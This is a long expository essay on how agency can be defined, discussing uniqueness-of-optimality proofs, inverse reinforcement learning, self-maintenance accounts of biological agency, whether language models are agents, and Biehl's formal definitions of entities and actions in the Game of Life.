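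Perhaps real agents are those whose policy is the *only* optimal one for some environment. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that exactly the deterministic systems meet this condition.

A thermostat that acts only twice shows how the proof works. It outputs "on" or "off", reads "cold" or "warm", and then outputs "on" or "off" again. Its policy is to start with "off", then switch on if the reading is "cold" and stay off if it is "warm". Suppose the environment sends "cold" or "warm" with equal probability, whatever the first output was. After the second output, the environment gives out ⊤ if both outputs followed the policy. If either output deviated, it never gives out ⊤.

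| Policy | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| off, then on if cold and off if warm | 1 |
| off, then on whatever the reading | ½ |
| off, then off whatever the reading | ½ |
| off, then off if cold and on if warm | 0 |
| on, then anything | 0 |

Only the thermostat's own policy is certain to succeed. For this to hold, both readings have to be possible, because if "warm" never occurred, a policy that always switched on at the second step would also be certain to succeed. Success also can't be certain until both outputs have been produced, because otherwise the second output wouldn't matter.

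This construction works even if the thermostat controls temperature badly. If it heated the room only when the room was already warm, we would change which outputs the environment accepts. For the broken thermostat, the environment would accept "20 degrees" both times. The system acts as if it believed that doing anything else would leave it no chance of success.

A system that runs forever has no last step after which it could succeed. McGregor and colleagues therefore let the environment give out ⊤ with probability ¾ at each step for as long as the system keeps to its policy, so a system that never deviates is certain to succeed eventually. If it deviates at its first output, it gets only the chance at that step, and its probability of success is ¾. If it deviates at its second, it gets two chances, and the probability is 15/16. A deviation at any later step still leaves some chance that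 the system has not yet succeeded and never will.

Random policies fail the condition because they can't be uniquely optimal. Suppose a system tosses a coin to decide between two deterministic policies. Its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of the two is as likely to succeed as the system is, or more likely.

This is a bad test for agency. It passes a rock that always rolls the same way and fails a bacterium that changes direction partly at random, although the bacterium has a much better claim to be an agent.

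McGregor and colleagues describe their theorem as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It implies that the behaviour of agents has no special feature that would let an observer tell whether a system is an agent. They see this as a challenge to attempts to detect agency from behaviour, including Bayesian ones. We often blame uncertainty about an animal's goals on not having watched it for long enough, but more observation would not help here. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including how the system would respond to inputs that never occur. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same assumption.

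These interpretations need not be equally good. McGregor and colleagues suspect that it will "rarely if ever be fruitful" to explain a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must act exactly as it does. We can identify that belief only once we know the agent's whole policy, so it can't help us predict anything. They consider their framework limited because it can't rank the interpretations it permits.

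The framework also doesn't specify how a system represents its beliefs. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks a jar holds seven biscuits but has never formed the belief that the number of biscuits squared is 49, although both beliefs describe the same jar. Such differences could matter when explaining delays and errors.

A defender of behavioural definitions can accept all this. The theorems show that "optimal for some goal" is an empty condition, but other conditions on behaviour may not be, and the obvious next step is to strengthen this one.

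### What would narrow the choice?

McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer may lie in real systems' limited memory and time. Their example is an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits, who must leave at the second exit but can't remember passing any. Always turning off fails because the driver takes the first exit, and never turning off fails too. If the driver continues with probability q at each exit, the chance of leaving at the second is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is ½. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory, although it succeeds a quarter of the time.

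To use this idea, we have to know what the system is capable of. A driver with a perfect memory could also toss a coin at every exit, but would then be doing badly at an easy task. The policy is the same as the forgetful driver's, so the difference lies inside the driver.

Limits of this kind also can't eliminate any interpretation by themselves, because a policy that is the best of all policies is still the best when we compare it with fewer alternatives. The restriction adds an interpretation for the absent-minded driver and leaves the broken thermostat with the one it had.

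We could instead attribute only goals and beliefs that have short descriptions. This would rule out an environment that tests for an animal's exact policy, because its description has to contain a copy of that policy, which would be very long. The limit doesn't help with a thermostat, whose policy, "on below 19, off above 21", takes no more words than the goal "keep the room at about 20". Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also still applies if the system may be irrational, because a short goal is no use if we need a long list of biases to get from it to the behaviour.

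Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice to work out what people want by explaining their biases as the best use of a limited brain. They add that this approach assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

Another remedy is to require the attributed environment to match the real one. This excludes the palace. It also resolves many everyday cases in which different combinations of goal and belief would explain the same behaviour. A man who carries an umbrella on a sunny day may want to stay dry and expect rain, or he may know that it will be fine and simply like umbrellas. If we assume that he is right about the weather, only the second explanation is left, but that assumption may be false, since he may have seen a bad forecast. Even a system that is right about everything around it could still have an odd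 goal. As far as its behaviour shows, it may aim only to do what it does.

We can learn more from experiments that vary the task. Suppose the commuter takes the park route on 80% of mornings and the street on 20%. Cao and colleagues assume that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's total value to the agent, now and later, and λ measures how random its choices are. Under this assumption, the 4 to 1 preference means the park route is worth λ ln 4, or about 1.39λ, more than the street. If x is how much better the park is as a walk and y is the value of passing the bakery, then x + y ≈ 1.39λ.

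Now the bakery moves to the end of the street, and the commuter starts taking each route half the time. The two routes must be worth the same, so x − y = 0. Therefore x and y are both about 0.69λ, and the commuter likes the park and the bakery equally.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If we observe an agent's policies in two sufficiently different environments, or with two sufficiently different attitudes to future rewards, then either no reward function fits both policies or we can recover the reward function up to an added constant. The first possibility is an advantage because it means a system can fail the test.

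But the calculation assumes that the commuter knew the bakery had moved and that their tastes stayed the same. If they hadn't heard about the move, they would still take the park 80% of the time. We would then get x − y = 1.39λ and conclude that they didn't care about the bakery at all. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far a person's behaviour can depart from several standard models of choice before such inferences go wrong. If a system detects a change of task only through its inputs, a complete policy already covers its responses to both tasks, so the experiment mainly adds the requirement that one goal account for both.

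For many purposes we only want to know what the system will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on how well behavioural data can predict what an agent will do in new environments. They assume that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour. This is sensible for some AI systems, but whether it holds for an unfamiliar one is part of what we would want to find out.

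Examining a system's internal state does not by itself show what the system believes, because somebody still has to decide which state stands for which belief. According to *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), that choice "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself". If it makes sense to ask which interpretation is correct, the answer depends on something outside the system, such as what its designer intended. A thermostat has a designer we can ask, but a bacterium does not, so if it has a goal of its own, something else must determine what that goal is. The most obvious candidate is what the bacterium needs to stay alive.

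## Can agency be defined by how a system keeps itself going?

A bacterium that stops taking in food falls apart, whereas a stone remains a stone without doing anything. Jonas traced purpose to this difference, but thought that someone who knew only physics would miss it. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues tried to describe the difference in terms such a person could use, and proposed the result as a definition of an agent to replace the ones they had criticised. Their definition concerns how a system's processes support one another, which may not be visible from outside. If they are right, behaviour alone is not enough to determine whether something is an agent.

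### The definition, clause by clause

In short, an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment (the way the two affect each other), according to norms that come from what it needs to survive. Under the full definition, a system is an agent only for a particular coupling, so a cell can be an agent with respect to its swimming but not with respect to the water that seeps through its membrane.

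| Clause | What it requires | A bacterium in sugary water |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Each process depends on at least one other in the network and enables at least one other, so that each would run down in isolation | Chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together |
| Environment | This consists of the outside processes that can affect the network and that the network affects | The sugar and other chemicals around the cell |
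| Needs | The network depends on certain conditions, which it determines itself and which depend on the environment | Enough sugar and not too much poison |
| Modulation | The system changes the conditions that govern the coupling | The cell changes how its flagella turn |
| Adaptiveness | The change helps to maintain some of the processes in the network | The cell reaches more sugar and keeps its reactions going |

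The network clause is supposed to make the system an individual. The bacterium's membrane and the reactions inside it depend on each other. The cell also needs sugar, but the sugar would last without the cell, so it belongs to the environment. This gives the bacterium a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer, as the regress argument requires.

Norms come from the ways the network can break down. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. Neither can a bacterium, so the laws alone don't tell us what it ought to do. But a bacterium lasts only while certain things happen, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants. Barandiaran and colleagues quote Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". A standard that matters only to a designer or an observer does not count as a norm. Norms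 can be a matter of degree, and for simple systems they treat "norm" and "goal" as the same thing.

An agent must also be the source of its activity. A network that needs food and can come to harm has to control its exchanges with its surroundings, for example by pumping ions across its membrane or by swimming. This modulation must also be adaptive, meaning that it helps keep the system going. That requirement excludes a person who trips over their own feet and falls off a cliff, because the fall does nothing to keep them going. Individuality, activity and norms thus all follow from one kind of organisation, as a generative definition requires.

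### Does it presuppose a goal or an observer?

Barandiaran and colleagues claim that the definition is not circular, because none of its terms presupposes agency. The terms to check are "depends on", "enables", "maintenance" and "adaptive".

One process depends on another, and the second enables the first, if the first would not continue without the second. An experimenter can test this by removing one process and watching what happens to the other. Neither the definition nor the test involves a goal, but the experimenter has to decide how long to watch. A person's heart stops within minutes if the lungs fail and within days or weeks if the kidneys do. Over millions of years, even a mountain range wears away unless something keeps lifting it.

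Maintaining a process often means keeping it within some range of states. That doesn't involve a goal either, but someone has to say which range counts as the same process. For example, some bacteria survive harsh conditions as spores, in which metabolism has almost stopped. We could say that the spore maintains its metabolism at a very low level, or that it maintains only the ability to restart it.

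"Adaptive" is the most suspect of these words, because it usually means "good for". Barandiaran and colleagues avoid that idea by defining it as helping to maintain some of the system's processes. Taken literally, this definition leaves no room for failure. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a chemical that resembles food but that it can't digest. The swim doesn't help to maintain anything, so it isn't adaptive, and the bacterium isn't an agent with respect to that swim. Yet norms were supposed to explain how an agent can act and fail. We could fix this by requiring only that the change *tends* to help, but then we would have to specify in which surroundings.

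The network may also be hard to identify. Barandiaran and colleagues ask, without answering, whether features of the environment that depend on the agent are part of the agent. A spider repairs its web and the web feeds the spider, so each would deteriorate without the other. Taken literally, the definition makes the web part of the agent. The same reasoning would combine a species of fig tree and the wasps that pollinate it into one agent. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that autonomous systems can overlap or contain one another, so these results don't contradict the definition, but they make it less clear how many agents there are in a given place.

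The claim that the definition isn't circular therefore seems right. It requires us only to recognise that one process stops without another, whereas Maes's definition required us to recognise trying. The new definition does not pass the stricter test of unlabelled variables. Barandiaran and colleagues recommend formalising it and trying it on an existing model. The choices it leaves open need not make agency a matter of opinion. Geologists also choose a time scale before they ask whether a slope is stable, but whether it is stable on that time scale is still a fact about the slope.

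### From a gas to a robot

Barandiaran and colleagues apply their three requirements to five cases:

| Case | An individual? | The source of the activity? | A norm of its own? | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the water helps the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
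| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium steering towards food by a process that depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas is not an individual, because its molecules keep moving whether or not the others are there, and only the container holds them together. The cell is an individual, but water enters it just because the concentrations inside and outside differ. If the cell opened or closed channels in its membrane to control the flow, it would qualify as an agent. Whether the kitten is an agent also depends on which coupling we consider. If it mews and its mother comes, it has changed the conditions of its own warming and qualifies as an agent in that respect.

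The tremor is harder to exclude than the table suggests. Shaking muscles give off heat, so in a cold room a tremor helps a little to keep the body at a survivable temperature, which makes it adaptive as the definition is worded. To exclude it, we have to add that the muscles must shake *because* shaking warms the body. This is true of shivering, which then counts as agency, although we would hardly call shivering something a person does. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the agent here is the body, not the person, since they allow for several levels of autonomy in one organism, such as the metabolic, immune and neural.

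A candle flame, which isn't in their table, meets the network clause. The heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces the heat. If any of these stops, the others soon stop too. The flame also needs oxygen, and its hot gases rise and draw in fresh air, which helps keep it burning. Whether this counts as modulation depends, as it did with the thermostat, on how we choose to model it.

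The definition is about processes, so a small wheeled robot can meet it even though its wheels and circuits would survive in separate drawers. Suppose the robot drives to a charger whenever its battery runs low. The current keeps the program running, the program steers the wheels, and the wheels take the robot to the charger, which restores the current. Each process would stop without the others, and the trip to the charger helps to maintain them all. The robot therefore qualifies if we choose these processes, but not if we choose the persistence of its parts.

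Later versions of the theory deal with both cases by placing stricter requirements on the network. Rama explains in *Autonomy and Development* that these versions are built on *constraints*, which are components that make a process possible and are left unchanged by it, as an enzyme speeds up a reaction without being used up. In an autonomous system, the constraints depend on one another for their continued existence, a property called "closure of constraints". A cell makes the enzymes it needs to make its membrane and its other enzymes, whereas a flame doesn't make its wick and a robot doesn't make its circuits. According to Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, this version, which Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio set out in a 2015 book, separates living cells from flames and hurricanes as well as from artefacts.

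The change is an improvement because it gives a reason for excluding the flame without mentioning agency. It also narrows the theory. Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a definition that could cover networks of habits or social practices as well as metabolism, but for habits and social practices it is less obvious what the constraints are, or whether they produce one another.

### Must the whole organism do the steering?

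The bacterium in the table must swim towards food, and its steering must depend on its metabolism. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues explain that adaptive modulation must not come from a subsystem that regulates the rest, a kind of central controller. If a controller follows a fixed norm whatever the state of the rest of the system, it acts on the system as an external constraint would.

Two bacteria might both swim towards sugar less readily when they are well fed. In one, the metabolism itself affects the steering, while in the other a separate mechanism records past meals and adjusts the steering accordingly. Their policies could be the same, but only the first bacterium would meet the condition in the footnote, so the definition conflicts with the view that behaviour is enough to define agency.

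The footnote also makes reflexes, such as blinking, hard to classify under the definition. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open the related question of how a system can be sensitive to its own norms if those norms come from the way all its processes depend on one another. For example, no single part of a bacterium detects whether the whole network of processes is in danger.

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticise talk of agency in biology and doubt that anyone could test whether a whole organism causes its behaviour. For example, a mammal's daily rhythm belongs to the whole animal, but a cluster of nerve cells in the brain largely controls it. To show that the animal as a whole was responsible, we would have to disturb the whole without disturbing any of its parts, which is impossible.

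The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replies that a part can act for the whole. Some regions of an insect's brain may start a turn, but they need other parts to supply sensory information and carry out the movement. This is reasonable, but it gives up the footnote's requirement, because a part that acts for the whole may still be in charge. It might be better to require only that the steering depend on the state of the rest of the system. We could test that by starving the bacterium and checking whether its steering mechanism responds, although we might have to look inside to find out why.

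### Is survival a goal or only an effect?

A bacterium must take in sugar to survive, but it does not obviously follow that it *ought* to take in sugar or that survival is its goal. A flame must have oxygen to keep burning, and few people would conclude that it ought to find some.

Fulda makes this objection by comparing two kinds of dependence. Survival depends causally on taking in sugar. A means depends on a goal in a different way. If a cheetah turns left in order to catch a gazelle, it would have turned right if that had been necessary to catch it. We can infer from the cheetah's need for food what would happen to it without food, but not what it would do to get food.

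The objection seems right about the step from "needs" to "ought", but it is weaker against the definition as a whole. Barandiaran and colleagues also require an agent to compensate for deviations from its norm, and a system that compensates would have done something different if the deviation had been different. But the definition then relies largely on the ability to compensate, which thermostats also have. The self-maintenance account adds a reason to regard one outcome, rather than any other that the system reliably produces, as the goal.

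Fulda also discusses a rival account by the philosopher Denis Walsh, which starts from the compensation. Walsh defines a goal as a state that a system tends to reach and keep under many conditions by drawing on a repertoire of possible responses. This treats the system as a black box, so it is a definition by policy. DiFrisco and Gawne object to such definitions because organisms also tend reliably towards death and towards the surface of the Earth. Fulda acknowledges that Walsh defines his basic terms by one another and draws no strict line between agents and other things.

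Fulda proposes combining the two accounts. Viscosity is a useful comparison. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, but all of them resist flowing to some degree, and physicists can describe that resistance without mentioning molecules. The molecules explain how each liquid comes to have that resistance. In the same way, the pattern of flexible behaviour would define agency, and closure of constraints would explain how matter can produce it.

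A system's pattern of behaviour isn't enough to decide whether it is an agent. A missile that follows a swerving aircraft behaves much like a cheetah that follows a gazelle, but Fulda denies that guided missiles are agents, on the grounds that their goals come from a designer. So the organisation underneath the behaviour has to help decide which systems are agents, as well as explain the behaviour.

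### Acting against one's own survival

Much of what organisms do makes little difference to their survival. As Fulda observes, an animal that fails to catch an insect has failed to reach its goal, but it doesn't usually die. Barandiaran and colleagues had partly anticipated this, saying that an agent may respond to a small tension or imbalance before it becomes a direct threat. An animal that misses one insect is slightly hungrier than it would have been, and if it missed them all it would starve.

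This doesn't explain behaviour that kills the animal. DiFrisco and Gawne describe the antechinus, a small marsupial whose males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon afterwards. Males kept away from females in experiments live longer. Mating may still satisfy the definition, which requires a change to maintain only *some* of the system's processes, because it presumably maintains a few of them for a while. But almost anything an animal does would pass that test.

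Another reply is that the behaviour maintains something other than the body. Each cigarette damages a smoker's lungs but also strengthens the craving that leads to the next, so the habit keeps itself going. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe a person as a network of habits that preserves its own identity through what the person does. In their example, a philosopher struggles to write a good paper because doing so is part of being a philosopher. We could explain a hunger strike similarly, since a striker who gave up might no longer be the person they had been.

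That account works fairly well for people, but it is strange for the antechinus, because mating doesn't preserve the male's identity as a mating animal for long. Perhaps the lineage maintains itself, but then the agent would seem to be the lineage and not the male. Rama cites an argument by the philosopher Laura Nuño de la Rosa that reproduction has goals which we can't reduce to self-maintenance, and the antechinus seems to support this. A male still qualifies as an agent because it looks for food and avoids predators. But the definition implies that it stops being an agent when it pursues a mate, even though we would usually say it pursues a mate just as actively as it hunts an insect.

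### Organisms that do not stay the same

Rama argues that growth causes a similar problem. The nineteenth-century embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer noticed that a caterpillar's biting mouthparts form inside the egg, before there is anything to bite. They don't help maintain the embryo as it is. Development replaces one organisation with another, and we can't work out what the later one should be like from what the earlier one needs to survive.

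Rama compares two ways in which cells control their genes. When *E. coli* has lactose but little glucose, it switches on the genes for digesting lactose. Digesting the lactose provides energy that keeps the cell going, so the self-maintenance account explains this case well. In a developing eye, signals between neighbouring cells determine which precursor cells become nerve cells and which become supporting cells called glia. A precursor cell that becomes a nerve cell is no longer a precursor cell, so it doesn't preserve itself by changing.

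Defenders of the theory have made it more dynamic. Leonardo Bich emphasises mechanisms that let an organism switch between ways of maintaining itself, and he and Derek Skillings consider how an organisation can persist through radical changes. Rama answers that an organism can survive a change without having changed in order to survive. A caterpillar has to survive its transformation into a butterfly, but that doesn't explain why it becomes a butterfly rather than a larger caterpillar.

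Rama does not offer a theory of where developmental goals come from. They can't simply come from the genes or the species if, as this school holds, an organism's norms must be its own. The objection is a bigger problem for the account of goals than for the list of agents. A caterpillar still qualifies as an agent because it keeps itself going and regulates what it eats. But if development and reproduction have goals, self-maintenance is only one source of goals among several, so it can't be a general explanation of what makes something a goal.

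### Does biology need agents at all?

Some biologists think the whole attempt to define agency this way is a mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) describes the current dispute. In 2022 Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh defined biological agency as a living system's capacity to participate in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. They argued that this idea could fill gaps left by explanations that focus on genes. DiFrisco and Gawne replied in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* that biological agency is "a concept without a research program".

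DiFrisco and Gawne divide goal-directedness into two kinds. People, and perhaps some other animals with complex brains, can represent goals to themselves. In all other organisms, what looks like pursuit of a goal is an adaptation, which natural selection explains. They question whether agency adds anything to that explanation. If a wound heals, we can study the signals and cells involved and how selection shaped them. Saying that it heals because the organism is an agent doesn't predict anything, and no experiment could remove the agency to see whether the wound still healed. They suspect that the concept applies human psychology to organisms without minds.

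Ball thinks agency is a phenomenon that needs explaining, and that they mistakenly treat it as a rival explanation. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not how a particular fox decides when to turn or whether to give up. Hunger is also an adaptation, and physiologists still study how it works. A phenomenon can also be real when its mechanism is known, as melting is even though we can explain it by thermal motion breaking the bonds between water molecules.

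They agree on more than the tone suggests. Ball accepts that agency has mechanisms, that it evolved, and that some of its supporters claim too much for it. Nobody in the exchange claims that "because of its agency" is a complete explanation of anything. The main difficulty, which Ball calls "a good point", is how to tell what a system's goal is when the system doesn't reach it. Ball replies that it is uncontroversial that a fox wants to catch the hare, and that we can in principle measure the processes that guide even a virus. This is persuasive for the fox, but simpler systems still raise the problem that many different goals fit the same behaviour.

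The self-maintenance account at least tries to solve that problem, and DiFrisco and Gawne discuss this account separately. They note that such theories define agency by features of cells that we can explain without mentioning agency, and conclude that the theories can do without the notion. But a non-circular definition is supposed to define agency in other terms, and being able to do without a word is no reason to doubt that it refers to something. Their objection is fair only against someone who also claims that agency is a cause in addition to the organisation that defines it.

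The philosopher Samir Okasha is more cautious, saying in Quanta Magazine that agency often seems to be just a fancy synonym for the ability to respond differently to different conditions, which biologists have always recognised. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who defends the concept, agrees that it must be useful to science, and the essay concludes that no theory yet supports a research programme. Mitchell's colleague Henry Potter proposes measuring separate dimensions of agency. The self-maintenance account could naturally start by measuring how far a system's responses depend on its own needs.

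### Goals from outside, and language models

Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system which satisfies only norms from outside, such as a program that someone has optimised for a fixed function, is not a model of agency. They can reply to the objection that natural selection also shaped bacteria from outside by saying that a system's present organisation matters, not its history. A bacterium that chemists assembled yesterday would need sugar as much as one that evolved, whereas the program needs nothing, however it was made.

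Norms that people learn from others are a less clear case. Barandiaran and colleagues count such a norm as a person's own if the person has internalised it and failing to meet it affects them, for example their social identity. Training also puts norms into a program, and errors during training change the program. The difference must be that the program has no identity that its errors could threaten, so excluding the program depends on the account of individuality.

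Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three requirements to language models such as ChatGPT in 2024 and concluded that they are not autonomous agents. People build these models and keep them running, so the models don't maintain themselves, and it is hard to say whether "the system" is the program, the text passing through it or the hardware. Their norms come from the function that engineers optimise in training. They partly meet the requirement of being the source of their activity. A prompt starts a model, but its own output then becomes part of its input, and engineers can add memory, planning, self-correction and tools. Barandiaran and Almendros note that such systems would easily count as agents if the mind is viewed as information processing, so their conclusion depends on accepting the 2009 definition.

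They also thought it too early to judge whether language models could work as if they were agents, because the models were still far behind people in tests of longer tasks. As of late 2026, language models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working alone or in large teams. This makes it harder to describe them as merely reacting to prompts. It doesn't change the other two verdicts, because a model that works well for a day is no more responsible for its own continued existence than one that answers a single question. A program that had to earn the money to rent its own servers, and changed its work when the money ran low, would be a harder case, for the same reason as the robot that drives to its charger.

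## Can entities, actions and perceptions be defined in a universe that runs on fixed laws?

A bacterium keeps itself going through chemical reactions, which are determined by the same laws of physics that hold in the empty water beside it. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) opens with the problem this raises. An agent is supposed to make things happen, but if the laws determine everything, the agent makes nothing happen. So it seems that either the laws leave something open or there are no agents.

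Biehl assumes that the laws determine everything, apart from any randomness they allow, and looks for another way to describe what agents do. Regions of space that contain people must differ in some way from regions that don't, if only because the empty ones "usually are vastly less dangerous". Biehl tries to state the difference using only the laws and what happens under them. Biehl takes the idea that an agent is an entity that acts, perceives and pursues goals from Barandiaran and colleagues. The thesis defines entities, action and perception, but not goals.

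### Gliders in a toy universe

Biehl works with simple artificial universes to make sure that the definitions are compatible with fixed laws. Each universe is a *multivariate Markov chain*, a collection of variables that take new values at every time step, with probabilities that depend only on the values one step earlier. None of the variables has a label such as "sensor" or "goal". Energy is also absent, because Biehl would rather discover that agents need it than assume so.

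The best-known example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Otherwise the cell is off at the next step. The rule is the same everywhere and involves no chance. One pattern, the glider, has five cells that are on. After four steps it has the same shape again, but one cell further along a diagonal. According to *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015), gliders arise naturally from small random arrangements of cells.

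In 2014 Randall Beer used the glider to explore Maturana and Varela's idea that living things are systems that produce themselves. A self-producing system must have a boundary and meet a closure condition, roughly that its processes keep recreating the arrangement that gives rise to them. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports that Beer found three patterns that meet both conditions: the glider, a row of three cells that flips between horizontal and vertical, and a two-by-two block that never changes. If even the block produces itself in this sense, self-production can hardly be enough for agency.

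Beer also examined what a glider can register about its surroundings, in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*. Some states of the neighbouring cells destroy the glider at the next step. Beer grouped the others by the state they leave it in. The glider can't distinguish between surroundings that leave it in the same state. Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, later worked out all the possible lives of a glider in sufficiently small grids, given how the glider and the rest of the grid constrain each other.

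Biehl considers Beer's work one of the most complete attempts to define an agent formally, but it contains no general rule for what counts as an entity. Suppose something disturbs a glider, which then returns to its cycle. We could say that the original glider is gone, or that it survived because it recovered. We could even say that any self-sustaining pattern that develops from another is the same individual, in which case a blinker (the flipping row of three) could turn into a glider and remain itself.

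### Why an entity is not a set of variables

A definition of entities must leave room for everything agents are known to do. If there is a green agent somewhere, Biehl argues, a definition that makes all entities blue must be wrong. The thesis derives three requirements from this principle:

1. An entity can have several parts, both in space and in time.
2. It can exchange the parts it consists of, as a glider moves onto new cells and an organism replaces its molecules.
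3. It can differ from one possible history of the universe to another, and may not exist in some of them.

Engineers usually represent an agent by a fixed set of variables, such as the contents of a robot's memory. The set can have several members, and these can differ from one time to another. But it can't meet the third requirement, because the same variables exist in every possible history and only their values change. If we identified a glider with the cells along its path, those cells would still exist in a history where the whole grid stayed off. They would also be the wrong cells for a glider that started somewhere else.

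Biehl, in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, adds a more technical difficulty. A rule that takes the whole grid and returns "the state of this glider" can have two equally good answers. One can place two gliders on a grid so that in seventeen steps the first will be exactly where the second is now and look the same. The grid then contains both the first glider's present state and an exact copy of its later state.

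The thesis therefore treats an entity as a *pattern*, which specifies the values of certain variables at certain times. At each step, a glider's pattern covers the five cells that are on and the 17 off cells that touch them. A single pattern covers the glider's whole life. If we instead looked for entities separately at each moment, as with Markov blankets, we would still have to decide, after two gliders collide, which later entity, if any, continues which earlier one.

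An *entity set* is the set of patterns we choose to count as entities. If it contained every possible pattern, half a glider together with half a block on the far side of the grid would be an entity.

### Parts that make one another more probable

Biehl proposes that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. A monkey's leg makes it much more likely that a monkey's body is nearby, but has little effect on the chance of finding a tree trunk. The same applies over time, since a monkey now makes a monkey one second later more likely.

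Let x be a pattern with probability p(x), and let π be a way of dividing it into parts b. The *specific local integration* of x for this division compares the probability of the whole with what it would be if the parts were independent:

mi_π(x) = log₂ [ p(x) / ∏ p(x_b) ]

The symbol ∏ means that we multiply the probabilities of all the parts. The *complete local integration* ι(x) is the smallest value that any division gives:

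ι(x) = min_π mi_π(x)

A pattern is an entity if ι(x) is greater than zero. Taking the minimum matters because a glider and a distant block are each strongly integrated, but the pair can be divided into two nearly independent parts.

The smallest example in the thesis has two variables, X and Y, and lasts three steps. Each variable is 0 or 1 and never changes, so the four possible starting combinations give four possible histories, each with probability ¼.

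| Pattern | Its probability | Product for the division with the lowest integration | Integration in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is 0 at steps 1 and 2 | ½ | ½ × ½ = ¼ | log₂ 2 = 1 |
| X is 0 at steps 1, 2 and 3 | ½ | ½ × ½ = ¼ | log₂ 2 = 1 |
| X is 0 at steps 1 and 3 | ½ | ½ × ½ = ¼ | log₂ 2 = 1 |
| X and Y are both 0 at step 1 | ¼ | ½ × ½ = ¼ | log₂ 1 = 0 |
| X and Y are both 0 at all three steps | ¼ | ½ × ½ = ¼ | log₂ 1 = 0 |

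Dividing the pattern in the second row into three parts would give ½ ÷ ⅛ = 4, or 2 bits, so a division into two parts gives the minimum. Excluding single values, which have no parts, each history contains eight entities, four for X and four for Y. No entity includes both variables, which seems right because they are unrelated. It is less satisfactory that X yields four overlapping entities where we would expect one, and that one of the four exists at steps 1 and 3 but not at step 2.

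Biehl then adds noise. At each step the pair of values stays the same with probability 0.97 and changes to each of the other three combinations with probability 0.01. The pattern in which X flips from 0 to 1 has probability 0.01, far below the ¼ expected if its parts were independent, so it isn't an entity. This is a good result, since a random flip shouldn't be part of anything. But the noise also links the two variables slightly. The pattern in which both are 0 for two steps has probability 0.2425, while the product of the separate probabilities for X and Y is 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.2401. The pair therefore becomes an entity, with an integration of about 0.01 bits. In a universe where most things affect one another a little, a threshold of zero could admit very many entities.

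The result also depends on how the universe might have started. If X is certain to start at 0, the pattern "X is always 0" has probability 1, as does each of its parts. Its integration is therefore zero and it is no longer an entity, although X behaves exactly as before. Likewise, if we run the Game of Life from a single known starting grid, everything that happens has probability 1, so there are no entities, not even gliders. To apply the definition, we need a probability for every way the universe could have begun. A programmer can choose these probabilities for a simulation, but it is unclear where we would get them for the real world.

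Parts can also make one another more probable without affecting one another. We can add a third variable Z that always starts with the same value as X and never changes. X and Z don't interact, but we can infer the value of each from the other, so together they form an entity, as would two copies of a letter in sealed envelopes.

Biehl acknowledges that soap bubbles probably also qualify as entities, because half a bubble lasts only a split second while a whole one can last for minutes. The definition of an entity can allow this, since nobody claims that all entities are agents, but the definitions of action, perception and goals then have to rule out bubbles as agents.

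### Acting without breaking a law

People once explained lightning as something Zeus did, and stopped when they understood how it works. Biehl concludes that we call an event an action when we can't observe or follow the mechanism that produces it. This would make action relative to how much the observer knows. To avoid that, Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, look for events that nothing in the entity's surroundings could predict. An entity acts at time t if there is an entity in another possible history that meets these conditions:

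1. Both entities exist at t and at the next step.
2. At t they occupy the same variables.
3. At t everything outside them is the same in both histories.
4. At the next step the two entities differ, either in their values or in which variables they occupy.

A glider can meet these conditions. The two gliders below cover the same 22 cells and differ only in the centre cell and the one below it. The surrounding cells are all off and are not shown.

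```
□ ■ □        □ ■ □
□ □ ■        □ ■ ■
■ ■ ■        ■ □ ■
```

Suppose two grids in the Game of Life are identical except for one glider, which will move down and to the right in the first grid and up and to the right in the second. The rest of the grid could even contain a huge pattern that works as a computer. That computer would be in the same state in both grids, so it couldn't predict which way the glider was about to go. If we count gliders as entities, the glider acts, although the rule of the game determines its whole path.

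According to Biehl and Polani, an agent can act in a universe with fixed laws as long as the state of its surroundings doesn't determine what it does next. The agent doesn't have to make anything happen beyond what the laws make happen.

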